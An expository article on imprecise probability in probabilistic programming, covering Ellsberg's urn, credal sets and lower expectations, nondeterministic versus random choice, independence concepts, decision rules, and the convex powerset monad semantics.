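# Combining nondeterminism and imprecise probability with probabilistic programs

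## Probability, nondeterminism and sets of distributions

A probabilistic program is a computer program that can make random choices with stated probabilities. It defines a probability distribution over outputs, and in many languages the programmer can also enter observations and ask how the distribution changes. But many unknowns have no reliable probabilities, such as what a particular driver will do at a junction or which weakness an attacker will try first. Some languages therefore also have nondeterministic choice, which lists the alternatives without giving them probabilities. A program with both kinds of choice represents a set of distributions, one for each way of settling the nondeterministic choices. Analysing it gives the smallest and largest probability of an event, instead of the single probability an ordinary probabilistic program would give. The mathematics of such sets is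 called imprecise probability.

### Ellsberg's urn

The standard example is an urn with 90 balls. Thirty are red, and the other sixty are green or blue in unknown proportion. If someone draws a ball at random, the probability of red is 1/3. The probability of green could be anything from 0 (all sixty are blue) to 2/3 (all sixty are green), and the same goes for blue.

In *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms* (1961), Daniel Ellsberg put two pairs of bets on such an urn to his readers and colleagues. His colours were red, black and yellow. Each bet pays $100 or nothing.

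| Bet | Wins on | Probability of winning |
|---|---|---|
| I | red | 1/3 |
| II | green | between 0 and 2/3 |
| III | red or blue | between 1/3 and 1 |
| IV | green or blue | 2/3 |

People very often prefer I to II and IV to III, and no single distribution can account for both preferences. Suppose the bettor had definite probabilities r, g and b for the three colours and always took the bet more likely to win. Preferring I to II means r > g, but preferring IV to III means g + b > r + b, and so g > r, which is a contradiction. The second pair of bets matters because someone who merely prefers red to green might suspect that the urn holds few green balls. That suspicion would make blue attractive, though. A bettor who prefers red to both green and blue would need green and blue each to have a probability below 1/3, when together they must make up 2/3.

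Ellsberg's evidence was informal, as he ran no controlled experiment. A minority of people had the opposite preferences, which are just as inconsistent, and some, such as the economists Paul Samuelson and Gérard Debreu, kept to the axioms or at least said they would. Ellsberg gave more weight to a number of thoughtful people who stood by their choices after he showed them the conflict with the axioms. They included L. J. Savage, the statistician whose axioms of rational choice these preferences violate.

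Discarding probability altogether does not help, because a bettor who looked only at the worst outcome would be indifferent between the four bets, any of which can lose. The bettor has partial information about the odds, which rules out most distributions but leaves all those of the form (1/3, λ, 2/3 − λ), with λ from 0 to 2/3. The smallest probability of winning across this set is 1/3 for I, 0 for II, 1/3 for III and 2/3 for IV. Ranking the bets by this value puts I above II and IV above III, which is the common pattern. Ellsberg himself proposed a milder rule, in which people act as if the worst were somewhat more likely than their best estimate indicates, without actually expecting it.

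### Credal sets and their bounds

A probability distribution over a finite list of outcomes gives each outcome a non-negative number, and the numbers add up to one. *Imprecise Probabilistic Programming, Precisely* (Liell-Cock and Staton, 2026) defines a credal set as a closed, convex set of distributions, all of them plausible and none privileged over the rest. Convex means that if two distributions belong to the set, so does every weighted average of them. Closed means that the set includes its boundary, so an event's probability has a smallest and a largest value within the set.

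For the urn, with the colours in the order red, green, blue, the credal set is the line segment from (1/3, 2/3, 0) to (1/3, 0, 2/3). The sixty green and blue balls allow only 61 different mixtures, each a point on that segment. Including the points in between does not change the bounds on any probability, because an average of two numbers always lies between the two. For the same reason, the extreme values of a probability always occur at corners of the set, so when there are finitely many corners, a computer needs to store only those.

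The lower probability of an event is the smallest probability that any member of the credal set gives it, and the upper probability is the largest. The lower probability of an event is one minus the upper probability that it does not happen, so each determines the other. Similarly, the lower expectation of a quantity is its smallest expected value across the set, and the upper expectation is its largest. For the $100 bet on green, these are $0 and about $67.

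Unlike ordinary probabilities, upper probabilities are only sub-additive (NC State course slides, 2022). For two events that cannot both happen, the upper probability of "one or the other" can be less than the sum of the two upper probabilities. Green and blue each have upper probability 2/3, which sums to 4/3, but "green or blue" also has upper probability 2/3. The sum is too high because it takes the green figure from an urn with sixty green balls and the blue figure from an urn with sixty blue ones, and no possible urn has both. Adding up worst cases component by component therefore gives a valid upper bound, but it may be very loose.

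The idea has two separate histories. In *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit* (1921), the economist Knight reserved "risk" for cases in which people know the distribution of outcomes across a group of similar instances, and "uncertainty" for cases in which they do not, usually because the situation is too unusual to belong to any group. Uncertainty that justifies no single distribution is therefore called Knightian uncertainty. Ellsberg turned the distinction into choices one can offer people, and Peter Walley worked out a general theory in *Statistical Reasoning with Imprecise Probabilities* (1991), which SIPTA, the field's learned society, lists as one of three historical reference works. In programming, Carroll Morgan, Annabelle McIver and colleagues at Oxford added random choice to Edsger Dijkstra's guarded command language in the 1990s. This small language for reasoning about programs already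 had nondeterministic choice.

### Random choice, nondeterministic choice and conditioning

*noDice* (Gürtler and Kaminski, 2026) describes a small language with a statement for each of the three things this kind of model needs.

- Random choice: `x = flip(0.3)` makes x true with probability 0.3 and false otherwise.
- Nondeterministic choice: `y = nflip()` makes y true or false, and the program gives no odds.
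- Conditioning: `observe(x or y)` discards every run in which both are false, and rescales the probabilities of the remaining runs so that they add up to one.

In a simplified version of that notation, Ellsberg's urn takes three lines:

```
red    = flip(1/3)
green  = nflip()
colour = if red then "red" else if green then "green" else "blue"
```

If the nondeterministic choice is true with probability q, green has probability 2/3 × q. As q ranges from 0 to 1, the program produces exactly the distributions in the urn's credal set. Liell-Cock and Staton express the same urn in their language Imp, where the unknown coin is also named so that a program can use it twice without introducing a second unknown.

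To compute a single probability for such a program, the analyst has to treat the nondeterministic choices as either demonic, made against the property under examination, or angelic, made in its favour. If the property is winning the bet on green, a demonic `nflip()` gives a probability of 0 and an angelic one gives 2/3. Demonic choice minimises the probability of an event when the property is that the event happens, but maximises it when the property is that the event, such as an accident, does not happen. Angelic choice suits decisions that the designer controls, where the analyst wants to know whether a good way of choosing exists.

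Suppose a reliable witness reports that the ball drawn from the urn is not blue, and we condition on this by adding `observe(colour != "blue")` to the program. If the urn has 30 green and 30 blue balls, the probability of red rises from 1/3 to 1/2. If it has 60 green balls, the probability stays at 1/3, and if it has none, the probability rises to 1. Conditioning therefore widens the probability of red from a single value, 1/3, to an interval from 1/3 to 1, even though the report is true and informative.

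All three statements occur together in Gürtler and Kaminski's main example, in which a plane is about to land while a vehicle crosses the runway. The vehicle starts to the left of the runway, and in each of three time steps it moves one place to the right with probability 0.5 if it is going slowly and 0.75 if it is going fast. The driver chooses the speed nondeterministically at each step. A sensor gives the correct position 90% of the time and a random position otherwise, and the program observes the readings "left", "on the runway" and "right" in that order. Over all possible choices of speed, the largest probability that the vehicle is still on the runway after the third step is about 3.6%.

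### Markov decision processes and schedulers

The usual mathematical model behind these calculations is the Markov decision process, or MDP. It has a set of states, each with one or more actions. At each step, a rule called a scheduler selects an action, which determines the probabilities of the possible next states. Once the scheduler is fixed, only randomness remains, and every event has an ordinary probability. Gürtler and Kaminski's tool turns a program into an MDP whose schedulers correspond to the distributions that the program describes.

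In a small MDP adapted from Liell-Cock and Staton, a robot crosses a road. The three states are the near side, the middle and the far side. Each of the first two has two actions, one for a bad road surface and one for a good one. The robot advances one place with probability 0.6 on a bad surface and 0.9 on a good one; otherwise it stays put. Once it reaches the far side, it remains there. How likely is the robot to be across after two moves?

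The calculation runs backwards. With one move left, a robot in the middle gets across with probability 0.6 at worst and 0.9 at best, and a robot on the near side cannot get across. With two moves left, a robot on the near side has to advance twice, so the minimum is 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36 and the maximum is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. One good move and one bad move, in either order, give 0.54. In larger models this method saves a great deal of work because it compares actions one state at a time instead of listing whole schedulers, whose number grows exponentially. Without a limit on the number of moves, both the minimum and the maximum would be 1, because even on the worst surface the chance of failing n times in a row is only 0.4 to the power n.

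A scheduler may also randomise. If it selects the good surface with probability q, the robot advances with probability 0.6 + 0.3q, which can take any value from 0.6 to 0.9. The same two actions therefore also model a robot whose success rate lies somewhere in that interval. Liell-Cock and Staton define their `interval` command in this way, as a nondeterministic choice between two coins whose biases are the interval's endpoints. Schedulers also differ in how much of the past their choices can depend on. This does not affect the values 0.36 and 0.81 here, but it changes the answer to other questions about the same robot.

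### The fair-coin fallacy

Replacing each `nflip()` in the program with `flip(1/2)` would remove the nondeterminism by treating the two outcomes as equally likely. Knight reasoned similarly about a man who knows that an urn holds red and black balls but not how many of each. He concluded that the man would have to treat the chances as equal in a wager. Ellsberg replied that many people, when asked about such a wager, feel no obligation to do so.

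Replacing a nondeterministic choice with a fair coin is unsound for a claim about the worst case. A fair coin is only one of many permitted ways to settle the choice, so the probability it gives lies between the lower and upper probabilities and need not equal either. In the runway program, replacing the driver's choices with fair coins lowers the probability that the vehicle is still on the runway from 3.6% to about 2.2%.

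That error is modest, but others can be much larger. Suppose a door has a fixed ten-bit code, harm follows if a visitor enters it correctly at the first attempt, and nobody knows whether the visitor has seen it. If the visitor's entry is modelled as ten fair coin flips, the probability of getting in is 1/1024, just under 0.1%. If it is modelled as ten nondeterministic choices, the probability can be as high as 1, because the visitor may know the code. Each further bit halves the first probability without changing the second. Gürtler and Kaminski point out that replacing nondeterministic choices with coin flips can give a result arbitrarily far below the true maximum.

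Proposals for guaranteed safe AI envisage a verifier that certifies an upper bound on harm. The bound must hold however the unknown choices turn out, so the verifier needs the upper probability of harm, which is the maximum over all schedulers that the model allows. An average over schedulers can be lower than this maximum, in which case the probability of harm under at least one allowed scheduler would exceed the certified bound.

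### Where unknown choices come from

How an analyst should treat a nondeterministic choice depends on why it is in the model. The driver on the runway, for example, is an agent whose behaviour is unknown. Such an agent can react to what has happened so far and do something different at every step. The agent may not be hostile, but a worst-case analysis does not assume that the agent is well-intentioned.

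Other choices are details that a designer has left open. The plan for a delivery robot might permit either of two corridors, and a later version will choose one. Replacing a program with one that has fewer possible behaviours is called refinement. Removing behaviours cannot increase the maximum harm, so an upper bound on harm for the open design also holds, without further analysis, for every finished design that refines it.

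A parameter known only within bounds, such as a success rate between 0.6 and 0.9, is different again because it has one value that does not change in response to anything, and measurement can narrow the interval. Treating it as an agent is safe, but can be needlessly pessimistic. For example, the robot ends its two moves in the middle of the road, where traffic could hit it, if exactly one of the moves succeeds. For a fixed success rate p, the probability of this is 2p(1 − p), which is at most 0.48 over the interval. An opponent who can see the robot and set the rate before each move can raise the probability to 0.60. The opponent's best plan is to choose 0.6 for the first move, then 0.6 again if the robot has reached the middle (to keep it there) and 0.9 if it has not (to bring it there), which gives 0.6 × 0.4 + 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.60.

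## What credal sets and probability intervals can express

A worst-case analysis often needs a bound on a number, such as the cost of an accident or the length of a delay, as well as on the probability of an event. Call any rule that attaches a number to each outcome a payoff. In symbols, the lower expectation of a payoff f over a credal set M is

L(f) = min { E_P(f) : P in M },

where E_P(f) is the ordinary expected value of f under the distribution P. If f is 1 when an event happens and 0 otherwise, L(f) is the event's lower probability. The upper expectation of f equals −L(−f), so L alone is enough.

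### Three axioms and the envelope theorem

Every lower expectation satisfies three axioms, for all payoffs f and g and every number c > 0.

- Bounds: L(f) is at least the smallest value of f.
- Superadditivity: L(f + g) ≥ L(f) + L(g).
- Positive homogeneity: L(cf) = c L(f).

Superadditivity holds because the worst cases for f and g may come from different distributions. Upper probabilities are subadditive for the same reason.

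Conversely, any function on payoffs that satisfies the three axioms is the lower expectation of exactly one closed convex set of distributions (the envelope theorem). Walley (1999), in *Towards a Unified Theory of Imprecise Probability*, therefore treats credal sets and lower expectations as two forms of one model, and advises using whichever makes the calculation easier. The general proof uses the Hahn–Banach theorem, but *A decision-theoretic approach to dealing with uncertainty in quantum mechanics* (2025) notes that for finitely many outcomes it is enough to know that a hyperplane can separate a closed convex set from any point outside it.

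To sketch the proof in the finite case, let L be a function that satisfies the axioms, and let M be the set of all distributions P with E_P(g) ≥ L(g) for every payoff g. This set is closed and convex. The remaining step is to show that for any payoff f, some P in M has E_P(f) = L(f).

1. Let C be the set of payoffs g with L(g) ≥ 0. By superadditivity and homogeneity, sums and positive multiples of payoffs in C are also in C. By the bounds axiom, C contains every payoff that is never negative.
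2. The axioms imply that adding a constant to a payoff adds the same constant to L. So for any small ε > 0, the payoff h = f − L(f) − ε has L(h) = −ε and lies outside C.
3. A hyperplane separates h from C. In other words, there are weights on the outcomes that give h a negative total and every payoff in C a total of at least zero. None of the weights can be negative, because C contains all the non-negative payoffs. Rescaled to add up to one, they form a distribution P.
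4. For every payoff g, the payoff g − L(g) is in C, so E_P(g) ≥ L(g), and P belongs to M. Since E_P(h) is negative, E_P(f) is less than L(f) + ε. As ε shrinks to zero, these distributions have a limit point in M, where the expected value of f is exactly L(f).

Separation also explains why two different credal sets cannot have the same lower expectation. If a distribution lies outside a credal set, some payoff has a smaller expected value under that distribution than under any member of the set.

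### What simpler representations leave out

A lower expectation assigns a value to every payoff, which is a lot to write down, so modellers often use representations that specify less. The table lists the common ones, each with a simple judgement that it cannot express.

| Representation | What the modeller specifies | A judgement it cannot express |
|---|---|---|
| Probability intervals | bounds for each outcome | with four outcomes, "a or b" has probability exactly 1/2 |
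| Belief function | probabilities attached to sets of outcomes | each of three outcomes has probability at most 1/2 |
| 2-monotone capacity | a lower probability for each event, subject to an extra inequality | two fair tosses may depend on each other in any way |
| Lower probability | an attainable lower bound for each event | a is at least as likely as b |
| Lower expectation | a lower bound for each payoff | a is strictly more likely than b |

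Probability intervals and belief functions can each express things that the other cannot, so the order of expressiveness is only partial. *Normal cones corresponding to credal sets of lower probabilities* (2022) classifies probability intervals as partially specified lower probabilities, with bounds only for single outcomes and their complements. If there are four outcomes, a, b, c and d, and "a or b" has probability exactly 1/2, then each outcome can have any probability from 0 to 1/2. But those four intervals also allow a and b to have probability 1/2 each, which would make "a or b" certain.

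A belief function does better here because it attaches a probability, or mass, to sets of outcomes and leaves open how each mass divides within its set. The lower probability of an event is the total mass of the sets that lie wholly inside it. A mass of 1/2 on {a, b} and 1/2 on {c, d} expresses the judgement exactly. A belief function also describes Ellsberg's urn, with mass 1/3 on {red} and 2/3 on {green, blue}. But no belief function can express the constraint that each of three outcomes has probability at most 1/2. Every pair of outcomes then has a lower probability of 1/2, so each of the three pairs would need a mass of 1/2, and the masses would add up to 3/2 instead of 1.

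Both models are special cases of 2-monotone capacities. A capacity gives each event a number between 0 and 1, and never gives a larger event a smaller number. It is 2-monotone if the lower probabilities of "A or B" and "A and B" add up to at least those of A and B. Walley's counterexample is a fair coin tossed twice, where someone may place the coin the second time to match the first result or to oppose it:

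```
same   = nflip()
first  = flip(1/2)
second = if same then first else not first
```

If `same` is settled before the first toss, each toss has probability exactly 1/2 of heads. The lower probability of at least one head is 1/2 and that of two heads is 0. These add up to 1/2, but 2-monotonicity requires at least 1. The order of the statements matters because programs that make all their random choices before their nondeterministic ones can express only belief functions. *Specifying Credal Sets With Probabilistic Answer Set Programming* (Mauá and Cozman, 2023) proves this for one family of logic programs.

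The Choquet integral, the usual formula for getting an expectation from a capacity, gives bounds that are too wide in this example. Its lower bound on the expected number of heads is the lower probability of at least one head plus that of two heads, which is 1/2. The corresponding upper bound is 3/2. Yet the expected number of heads is exactly 1 under every distribution in the set. The Choquet integral gives coherent bounds only for 2-monotone capacities, and Walley reports that most of the lower probabilities he has met in applications are not 2-monotone.

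### "a is at least as likely as b"

Even exact bounds for every event can lose information. Suppose there are three outcomes, a, b and c, and the modeller knows only that a is at least as likely as b. The credal set is a triangle with corners (1, 0, 0), (0, 0, 1) and (1/2, 1/2, 0). The probability of b is at most 1/2, so "a or c" has probability at least 1/2. The bounds for all the other events run from 0 to 1.

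The distribution (0, 1/2, 1/2) satisfies every event bound but makes b more likely than a. *Unifying Practical Uncertainty Representations* (2008) describes the event bounds as a projection of the credal set, and the set reconstructed from a projection can be larger than the original.

The difference matters for a payoff that gains 1 if a happens and loses 1 if b happens. Its expected values at the three corners are 1, 0 and 0, so its lower expectation over the credal set is 0. Under the event bounds alone, its lower expectation is −1/2, attained at (0, 1/2, 1/2). The event bounds therefore allow an expected loss that the original judgement rules out. This problem doesn't arise with a single distribution, because the probabilities of the outcomes determine every expected value.

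A lower expectation still cannot distinguish "at least as likely" from "more likely", because a closed set includes the boundary where the two probabilities are equal. Walley addresses this by listing the bets a person would accept, including bets on the boundary. The distinction rarely matters for bounding harm, since including the boundary does not change the bound. Storage is a more practical concern, because sets that come from comparisons can have exponentially many corners. It is therefore often better to store the inequalities and find the minimum by linear programming.

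### Two coins and several kinds of independence

Suppose each of two coins has a chance of heads somewhere between 0.4 and 0.6. How likely are they to show the same face?

Under a single distribution, two results are independent if their joint probabilities are products of the separate ones or, equivalently except for events of probability zero, if learning one result does not change the probabilities for the other. These definitions are not equivalent for a credal set. The product rule usually fails for some distributions in a convex set, because the set contains averages of its members and an average of two product distributions is usually not a product. For example, suppose two coins both have a 0.6 chance of heads or both have a 0.4 chance, with equal weight on the two cases. The probability of two heads is then (0.36 + 0.16)/2 = 0.26. Each coin separately has a 0.5 chance of heads, so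 the product rule would give 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25.

*Examples of Independence for Imprecise Probabilities* (Couso, Moral and Walley, 1999) uses coloured balls in urns to show that different situations need different definitions of independence. Here are four of them, worked out for the two coins.

| Assumption | Probability that the faces match |
|---|---|
| Unknown interaction: nothing is known about how the tosses are related | 0 to 1 |
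| Random set independence: each coin independently lands heads or tails with probability 0.4 each, and otherwise on its edge, after which someone turns it by an unknown method | 0.32 to 0.68 |
| Epistemic irrelevance: the first result does not change the bounds for the second | 0.40 to 0.60 |
| Strong independence: each coin has its own fixed bias, and the tosses are independent given the biases | 0.48 to 0.52 |

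Epistemic irrelevance allows the second coin's chance of heads to depend on the first result, as long as it stays between 0.4 and 0.6. If that chance is 0.6 after heads and 0.4 after tails, the faces match with probability 0.6. Strong independence excludes this case, so a modeller who assumes strong independence when the second result can depend on the first will get too narrow an interval for the probability of a match.

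Irrelevance also works in only one direction. In the same model, once the second coin has landed heads, the probability that the first did too can range from about 0.31 to 0.69, which is wider than the original interval. Requiring irrelevance in both directions gives epistemic independence. The coins can still match with probability 0.6 under this condition, for instance if heads-heads and tails-tails each have probability 0.3 and the two mixed results each have probability 0.2.

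### Two readings of a credal set

On one reading of a credal set, one of its distributions is correct and the modeller does not know which. Miranda calls this the sensitivity-analysis interpretation in *A survey of the theory of coherent lower previsions*. It suits a coin with a fixed but unknown bias, and strong independence is then a natural assumption for two unrelated coins.

On the other reading, which Walley prefers, the set describes a state of belief that supports some bets and not others. L(f) is the highest price a person would pay for the payoff f, and the upper expectation is the lowest price the person would accept for it. At prices in between, the person declines to trade. This account does not require a true distribution. Epistemic irrelevance fits it well, because it is the judgement that seeing one result would not change the prices for bets on the other.

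The axioms then require the prices to be consistent with one another. Miranda gives the example of Jack, a game-show contestant who draws a ball from an urn. One prize pays €10,000 for green, €5,000 for red and nothing for black. Another pays nothing for green, €5,000 for red and €9,000 for black. If Jack pays €5,000 for the first and €5,500 for the second, he spends €10,500 and can win at most €10,000. If he lowers the second price to €4,000, the two prices are consistent.

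Jack's two prices also imply limits on what he should pay for other bets. Suppose a third prize pays €2,000, €3,000 or €4,000 for the same three colours. Its lowest expected value over all distributions compatible with his two prices is €2,800, so he should be willing to pay up to that amount. Walley calls this natural extension. A modeller with a few expert judgements can use it in the same way to find the bounds that follow from them without further assumptions.

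### The argument for a second-order prior

A Bayesian critic can accept all this mathematics and still think the set unnecessary. The argument has four steps.

1. One member of the credal set is the true distribution.
2. A rational person can assign probabilities to rival hypotheses, including hypotheses about which distribution is true. These probabilities form a second-order prior.
3. Averaging the distributions with these probabilities as weights gives a single distribution over outcomes.
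4. A rational person maximises expected value under that distribution, so the set is no longer needed.

Someone who interprets the credal set as a state of belief can reject the first step. That step is also doubtful when the unknown is a person who reacts to the system, since their behaviour may have no fixed probabilities.

The probabilist Bruno de Finetti's derivation of precise probabilities from betting behaviour supports the second step. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Imprecise Probabilities* explains, his argument assumes that anyone unwilling to buy a bet at some price must be happy to sell it at that price. The statistician C. A. B. Smith questioned this assumption in 1961. Someone who declines both trades faces no sure loss, so avoiding sure loss does not require having a single price.

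Choosing the prior is also difficult. Suppose a component's failure probability lies between one in a million and one in a hundred. A uniform prior on the probability gives an average of about 0.5%, but a uniform prior on its logarithm gives about 0.11%. Both priors are attempts to express ignorance, yet their averages differ by a factor of almost five.

Averaging is sound if it is done over whole runs of the program, so that an unknown bias stays the same from one toss to the next. The dispute is about how to use the average. A decision-maker may reasonably want the best one, but a verifier can't use it as an upper bound.

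The critic is often right that a cautious person making a single decision acts on a pessimistic prior. But that prior changes with the bet, and no single prior fits the common choices in Ellsberg's urn.

A better objection is that the endpoints of an interval also need evidence to justify them. The worst case may depend entirely on whether an endpoint is 0.6 or 0.59, while an average over the interval hardly changes. This is a real weakness of credal sets. If a factory has records for thousands of similar components, the distribution of their failure rates is evidence, and the model should include it as random choice. Without such records, the prior may determine the answer, and a credal set at least makes that dependence visible.

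### Choosing between options

A credal set alone does not determine what to do, because one option may be better under some of its distributions and worse under others. Suppose a courier has to deliver a parcel through one of two gates. Exactly one gate is open, and the probability p that the north gate is open is between 0.3 and 0.7.

| Option | North gate open | South gate open | Expected value |
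|---|---|---|---|
| Go north | 10 | 0 | 3 to 7 |
| Go south | 0 | 10 | 3 to 7 |
| Wait | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Turn back | 2 | 2 | 2 |

Maximin expected value selects the option with the highest lower expectation. Here that option is waiting, which guarantees an expected value of 4 whatever p is.

Maximality rejects an option f only if some other single option g is better under every distribution in the set, that is, if L(g − f) > 0. Waiting eliminates turning back. Nothing eliminates waiting, since going north is better than waiting only when p is above 0.4, and going south only when p is below 0.6. The courier must choose among the three remaining options on other grounds. Maximality depends on the lower expectations of differences between payoffs, which can be wrong when computed from event bounds.

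*Normal form backward induction for decision trees with coherent lower previsions* (2011) mentions E-admissibility as one way to choose with a credal set. It keeps every option that is best under at least one distribution in the set. Going north is best when p is at least 0.5, and going south is best when p is at most 0.5. Waiting, which maximin recommends, is never best, because one of the gates always has an expected value of 5 or more.

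If the courier can choose a gate by tossing a fair coin, the toss has an expected value of 5 for every p. Maximality then eliminates waiting, and maximin ranks the coin toss above all four original options. But this works only if the toss does not affect which gate is open. Someone who could see the coin and then lock the chosen gate would reduce the courier's payoff to zero.

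## Giving meaning to programs that mix random and nondeterministic choice

The examples so far were small enough to analyse as a whole. Larger programs need a denotational semantics, which assigns each part of a program a mathematical object as its meaning and computes the meaning of the whole from the meanings of the parts. Two parts with the same meaning are then interchangeable, and a verifier can check a component once and reuse the result wherever it appears.

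The meaning of a program is a function from inputs to probability distributions if the program has only random choice, and a function from inputs to sets of possible outputs if it has only nondeterministic choice. For a program with both, the meaning can be a function from inputs to sets of distributions, but not all sets of distributions can be allowed.

### Monads and sequencing

A monad is a rule for running one program after another when each produces something more complicated than a single value. One part, the unit, turns a plain value into a trivial result. For sets, the value a becomes {a}, and for distributions, it becomes the distribution that gives a with probability 1. The other part combines the result of a first program with a second program that starts from a single value. For sets, we run the second program from every possible output of the first and take the union of the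 results. For distributions, we average the results, weighted by the probability of each output of the first.

The rule has to satisfy three laws. Two of them require that a step which only returns a value has no effect, whether it comes before or after another program. The third, associativity, requires that a three-line program has the same meaning whether the first two lines or the last two are combined first. This law is needed because the program's text doesn't specify how to group its lines.

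### An ignored coin that changes the answer

The following program flips a fair coin and then does the same thing in both branches.

```
coin = flip(1/2)
out  = if coin then (if nflip() then "a" else "b")
       else (if nflip() then "a" else "b")
```

Suppose each branch means the plain set {a, b}, where a stands for the distribution that gives "a" with certainty, and likewise for b. To combine the branches, we pick one element for heads and one for tails and average them. Picking a twice gives a, picking b twice gives b, and picking one of each gives ½a + ½b, so the program means {a, b, ½a + ½b}. But the two branches are identical, so the coin should make no difference, and without it the program means {a, b}. Varacca (2002), in *The powerdomain of indexed valuations*, makes the same calculation for a coin of any bias.

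Varacca and Winskel, in *Distributing probability over nondeterminism*, show that the problem also breaks associativity. In the notation used here, their example is:

```
x = flip(1/2)
x = false
x = nflip()
```

If we combine the first two lines, x is certainly false, and the third line then gives {false, true}. If we instead combine the last two lines first, they give {false, true} for either initial value of x. When we then add the first line, we pick an element of that set for each result of the coin, so the even mixture is also a possible result. Under this second grouping, the nondeterministic choice can depend on a coin whose value the program has already overwritten.

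### The no-go theorem

A cleverer way of combining the sets might seem to be the answer. In 1969 the mathematician Jon Beck showed that two monads combine into one whenever there is a distributive law between them. The name comes from the rule that turns a(b + c) into ab + ac. In this case the law would turn every distribution over sets into a set of distributions, and it would have to satisfy four axioms. Two of them concern trivial cases:

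- If the set {a, b} has probability 1, the result is {a, b}, with a and b now standing for certain outcomes.
- If every set in the distribution has only one element, the result contains only the corresponding distribution over those elements.

Renaming the outcomes before applying the law must also give the same result as renaming them afterwards. Varacca and Winskel prove that no such law exists, and they credit the proof to the computer scientist Gordon Plotkin. Take a fair coin that selects either the set {a, b} or the set {c, d}, and let R be the set of distributions that the law produces from it.

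1. Rename c to a and d to b. Both sets become {a, b}, so {a, b} has probability 1 and R must turn into {a, b}. Each distribution in R therefore puts all its probability on a and c, or all of it on b and d.
2. Rename c to b and d to a instead. Both sets again become {a, b}, since the order of the elements does not matter. Each distribution in R therefore puts all its probability on a and d, or all of it on b and c.
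3. Together, these conditions force each distribution in R to give a single outcome with certainty.
4. Now rename b to a and d to c. The coin selects {a} or {c}, so R must turn into the even mixture of a and c. But renaming a certain outcome can only give another certain outcome, which is a contradiction.

*No-Go Theorems for Distributive Laws* (Zwart and Marsden, 2020) identifies the conditions under which the argument works. Choosing between two identical options must change nothing, whether the choice is random or nondeterministic, and the order of nondeterministic options must not matter. The other conditions are technical and restrict which variables can appear in equal expressions. Many other pairs of monads meet all these conditions and so have no distributive law either. Zwart and Marsden also report a stronger result by Dahlqvist and Neves, who proved that no sequencing rule of any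 kind makes plain sets of distributions into a monad.

### Convex sets and their equations

The standard fix is to include the extra distributions from the start. A nondeterministic choice between a and b then means the set of all mixtures of the two, the line segment from a to b. Averaging this segment with itself gives the same segment, so a coin flip whose result is ignored has no effect. In the three-line program, both groupings now give all distributions over true and false. The resulting rule for sequencing is the convex powerset monad, and a program becomes a function from inputs to convex sets of distributions.

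Equations lead to the same answer. Write "x or y" for nondeterministic choice and "x +p y" for a random choice that selects x with probability p and y otherwise, where p is strictly between 0 and 1. The equations are:

```
x or y = y or x
x or (y or z) = (x or y) or z
x or x = x

x +p y = y +(1-p) x
x +p x = x
x +p (y +r z) = (x +s y) +t z,  where t = p + (1-p)r and s = p/t

(x or y) +p z = (x +p z) or (y +p z)
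```

A structure that satisfies them is a convex semilattice. Only the last equation connects the two kinds of choice, but together with x +p x = x it forces convexity:

x or y = (x or y) +p (x or y) = x or y or (x +p y) or (y +p x).

The first step treats "x or y" as a single program and replaces it with a coin flip between two copies of that program. The second step distributes the coin flip over the options. The equations therefore imply that a choice between x and y already includes every mixture of them.

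For a long time the convex construction looked like an ad hoc workaround. Petrişan's *Compositionality of Effects in Semantics and Automata Theory* presents a more systematic derivation, which Goy and Petrişan published in 2020. They drop the axiom that {a, b} with probability 1 must stay {a, b}, and there is a weak distributive law that satisfies the other three. It picks a distribution on each set, averages them with the given probabilities, and collects the results of all possible picks. When {a, b} has probability 1, this produces the whole segment from a to b. The general theory of weak laws then yields the convex powerset monad. Goy, Petrişan and Aiguier point out that Plotkin's argument relied on the dropped axiom. In *Convexity via Weak Distributive Laws*, Bonchi and Santamaria (2022) find that the corresponding law for a more general class of weights than probabilities also amounts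 to taking a convex closure.

### Sequencing a two-line program

Suppose rain makes a train more likely to be late. The chance of rain is 20% or 60%, depending on which of two forecasting models is right. On a dry day, there may be a signal fault, which delays the train with probability 0.1.

```
rain = if nflip() then flip(0.2) else flip(0.6)
late = if rain then flip(0.5) else (nflip() and flip(0.1))
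```

The convex powerset monad combines the lines as follows.

1. The first line gives a set of distributions in which the probability of rain, r, ranges from 0.2 to 0.6.
2. The second line gives one set for each value of `rain`. If it rains, the probability of a delay is exactly 0.5. If it is dry, this probability, d, ranges from 0 to 0.1.
3. Pick one distribution from each of these sets and average. The probability of a delay is 0.5r + (1 − r)d.
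4. Collect the results of all possible picks. They run from 0.10, when r = 0.2 and d = 0, to 0.34, when r = 0.6 and d = 0.1.

Plain sets would give only the four values 0.10, 0.18, 0.30 and 0.34. The set in step 4 is convex whenever the sets in the first two steps are. Swapping two lines that don't depend on each other can still change the result. Liell-Cock and Staton (2025) fix this defect in *Compositional Imprecise Probability* by naming the nondeterministic choices.

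A verifier that needs only the bounds can work backwards, as in the example of the robot crossing the road, and store one number per state instead of a set of distributions. Let the payoff be 1 if the train is late. Just before the second line, the smallest expected payoff is 0.5 if it is raining and 0 if it is dry, so just before the first line it is 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0 = 0.10. The largest expected payoffs before the second line are 0.5 and 0.1, which give an upper bound of 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.34 before the first. McIver and Morgan's weakest-preexpectation calculus applies this method to whole programs, but Gürtler and Kaminski show that it fails once a program contains observe statements.

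### Three powerdomains

A program with loops may run forever, so the probabilities of its possible results can add up to less than 1. Semantics for such programs use an order in which one distribution is below another if it gives no result a higher probability. The program that never finishes is at the bottom. The spaces of sets that respect this order are called powerdomains. The three standard ones differ in how they compare a set of options with a single option. The table shows what each one records about the probability of finishing with result a.

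| Program | Lower (Hoare), angelic | Upper (Smyth), demonic | Convex (Plotkin) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Return a | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Either return a or loop forever | 1 | 0 | 0 to 1 |
| Loop forever | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The lower powerdomain adds the rule that an extra option never moves a program down the order. This preserves the best case but loses the information that the program in the middle row might never finish. The upper powerdomain adds the opposite rule, that an extra option never moves a program up. This preserves the worst case but loses the information that the same program might return a. The convex powerdomain has neither rule, so it distinguishes all three programs. It loses only the information about whether a program offers options that lie between two others in the order. "Convex" refers to filling in these intermediate options, and the version for probabilistic programs also closes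 its sets under mixtures.

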